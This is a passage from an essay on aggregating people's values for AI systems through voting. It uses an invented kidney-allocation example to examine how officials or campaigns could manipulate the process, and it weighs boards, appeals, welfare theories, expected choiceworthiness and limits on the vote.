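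Baum and Slavkovik object that social choice can't avoid moral commitments. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam. A vote on the final decision would hide the steps that lead to it. Somebody has to list what matters, such as the child's nakedness, the picture's historical importance, and the privacy of a woman who is still alive. Suppose removing the picture scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4. A program that permits any option with a positive score may do either, but one that puts preserving history first must leave the picture up.

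This objection does not defeat the case for an explicit rule. Conitzer and colleagues do not claim that voting theory removes the moral choices, and they warn that designers who "correct" people's answers for psychological biases could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. An explicit rule leaves the designers' power in place but gives other people something definite to challenge, though their challenge may fail.

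### Accepting the risk or policing it

Designers could accept that people will manipulate the system, but Baum rejects this option wherever there is significant potential for manipulation. Accepting the risk is sensible for a program that picks the music in a café. For a program that allocates kidneys, accepting it helps the people who already benefit from the bias, and they would oppose fixing it.

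Baum instead proposes governing the process, with different people handling different threats. Designers would protect the rules, journalists and teachers would support good public debate, police would deal with crimes, and diplomats would try to prevent wars over powerful systems. He wants these measures to fit the system. For example, a system that learns from votes needs protection against propaganda, and one that extrapolates values needs people to watch the extrapolation.

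For the kidney vote, this could mean an independent board, appeals and a new vote every few years. The board could stop the official from changing the options. Appeals should let patients challenge the rule itself as well as mistakes in applying it, because checking the software won't reveal the wrong done to a patient it ranked correctly under a rigged policy. The policy would expire on a fixed date, so its supporters would have to persuade voters again to keep it.

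Each of these safeguards has a weak point. If the health service appoints the board, the official can fill it with friends. Appeals favour patients who can afford lawyers. Frequent votes let people correct a manipulated result, but they also give a rich campaign more chances to win. The campaign can time its advertising for the weeks when a short-lived effect matters most. Splitting the appointments between patients, doctors and the courts would make the board harder to capture, though the people who choose which groups make appointments also have interests.

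### Replacing the vote

An AI that maximises people's experienced welfare doesn't base its goal on their values, so propaganda that changes those values can't change the goal. Baum thinks welfare-based theories might suit AI better once designers take manipulation into account. But somebody has to choose the theory and define welfare, and Baum notes that people could also manipulate the system by altering how much sentient beings can feel. A system that relied on patients' own reports of suffering would reward those who exaggerated.

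Experts who can't agree on one theory could combine several. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which scores each option under every theory and weights each score by how likely that theory is to be right. In this invented example, the experts have three views about what matters most.

| What matters most | Chance of being right | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
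|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting | 20% | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 50% | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Severity of illness | 30% | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted score | – | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Policy B wins narrowly. If the experts move one percentage point from years of life to severity, C wins by 5.86 to 5.81. Nobody can measure the chance that a moral theory is right to within a point, so an official who appoints the experts can get her policy by picking people whose views slightly favor it. She would have to influence only a handful of experts instead of a hundred voters.

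### Setting limits on the vote

Baum suggests combining the two approaches in an AI that mainly maximises total welfare but follows social choice wherever that would not significantly reduce welfare. How much say the public gets then depends on what counts as "significantly". Suppose the service treats years of life as a rough measure of welfare, and that, per hundred transplants, policy B gains 1,000 years of life, C gains 970 and A gains 940. The public may use the Borda count to choose among the policies that lose no more than a set share of the best total.

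| Loss allowed | Policies open to the vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A, B and C | C |
| 5% | B and C | B |
| 2% | B | B, without a vote |

The official would ask for a 5% limit. It sounds moderate, leaves the public a choice, and secures policy B for her by 51 votes to 49.

Steingrüber and Baum describe other ways to divide the work between experts and the public. Experts could decide some kinds of cases and the public others, or the public could list the considerations that matter while experts add missing ones or veto bad ones. The veto would let experts remove racial prejudice from a kidney policy, but they could also remove any other view they disliked unless the process limited their grounds in advance.

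Absolute limits have no percentage to adjust. They might require that no policy depend on race, that nobody lose standing for her opinions, and that no vote abolish the next vote. The last two are the easiest to justify to people with different values, because anyone who hopes to change the result later needs them. Limits on outcomes are more open to abuse. For example, the official could present her ten-year survival condition as a patient's right not to undergo a futile operation, and so put most of policy B beyond the reach of any vote.

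Lawyers, ethicists and the company that owns the system are the people most likely to write these limits, and they may entrench their own mistakes. Swiss men in 1959 could have put the exclusion of women from voting on such a list. One remedy is to let voters amend a limit if large majorities approve the change twice, several years apart. That would defeat a campaign whose effects fade within months, but not one that an AI assistant renews every day.
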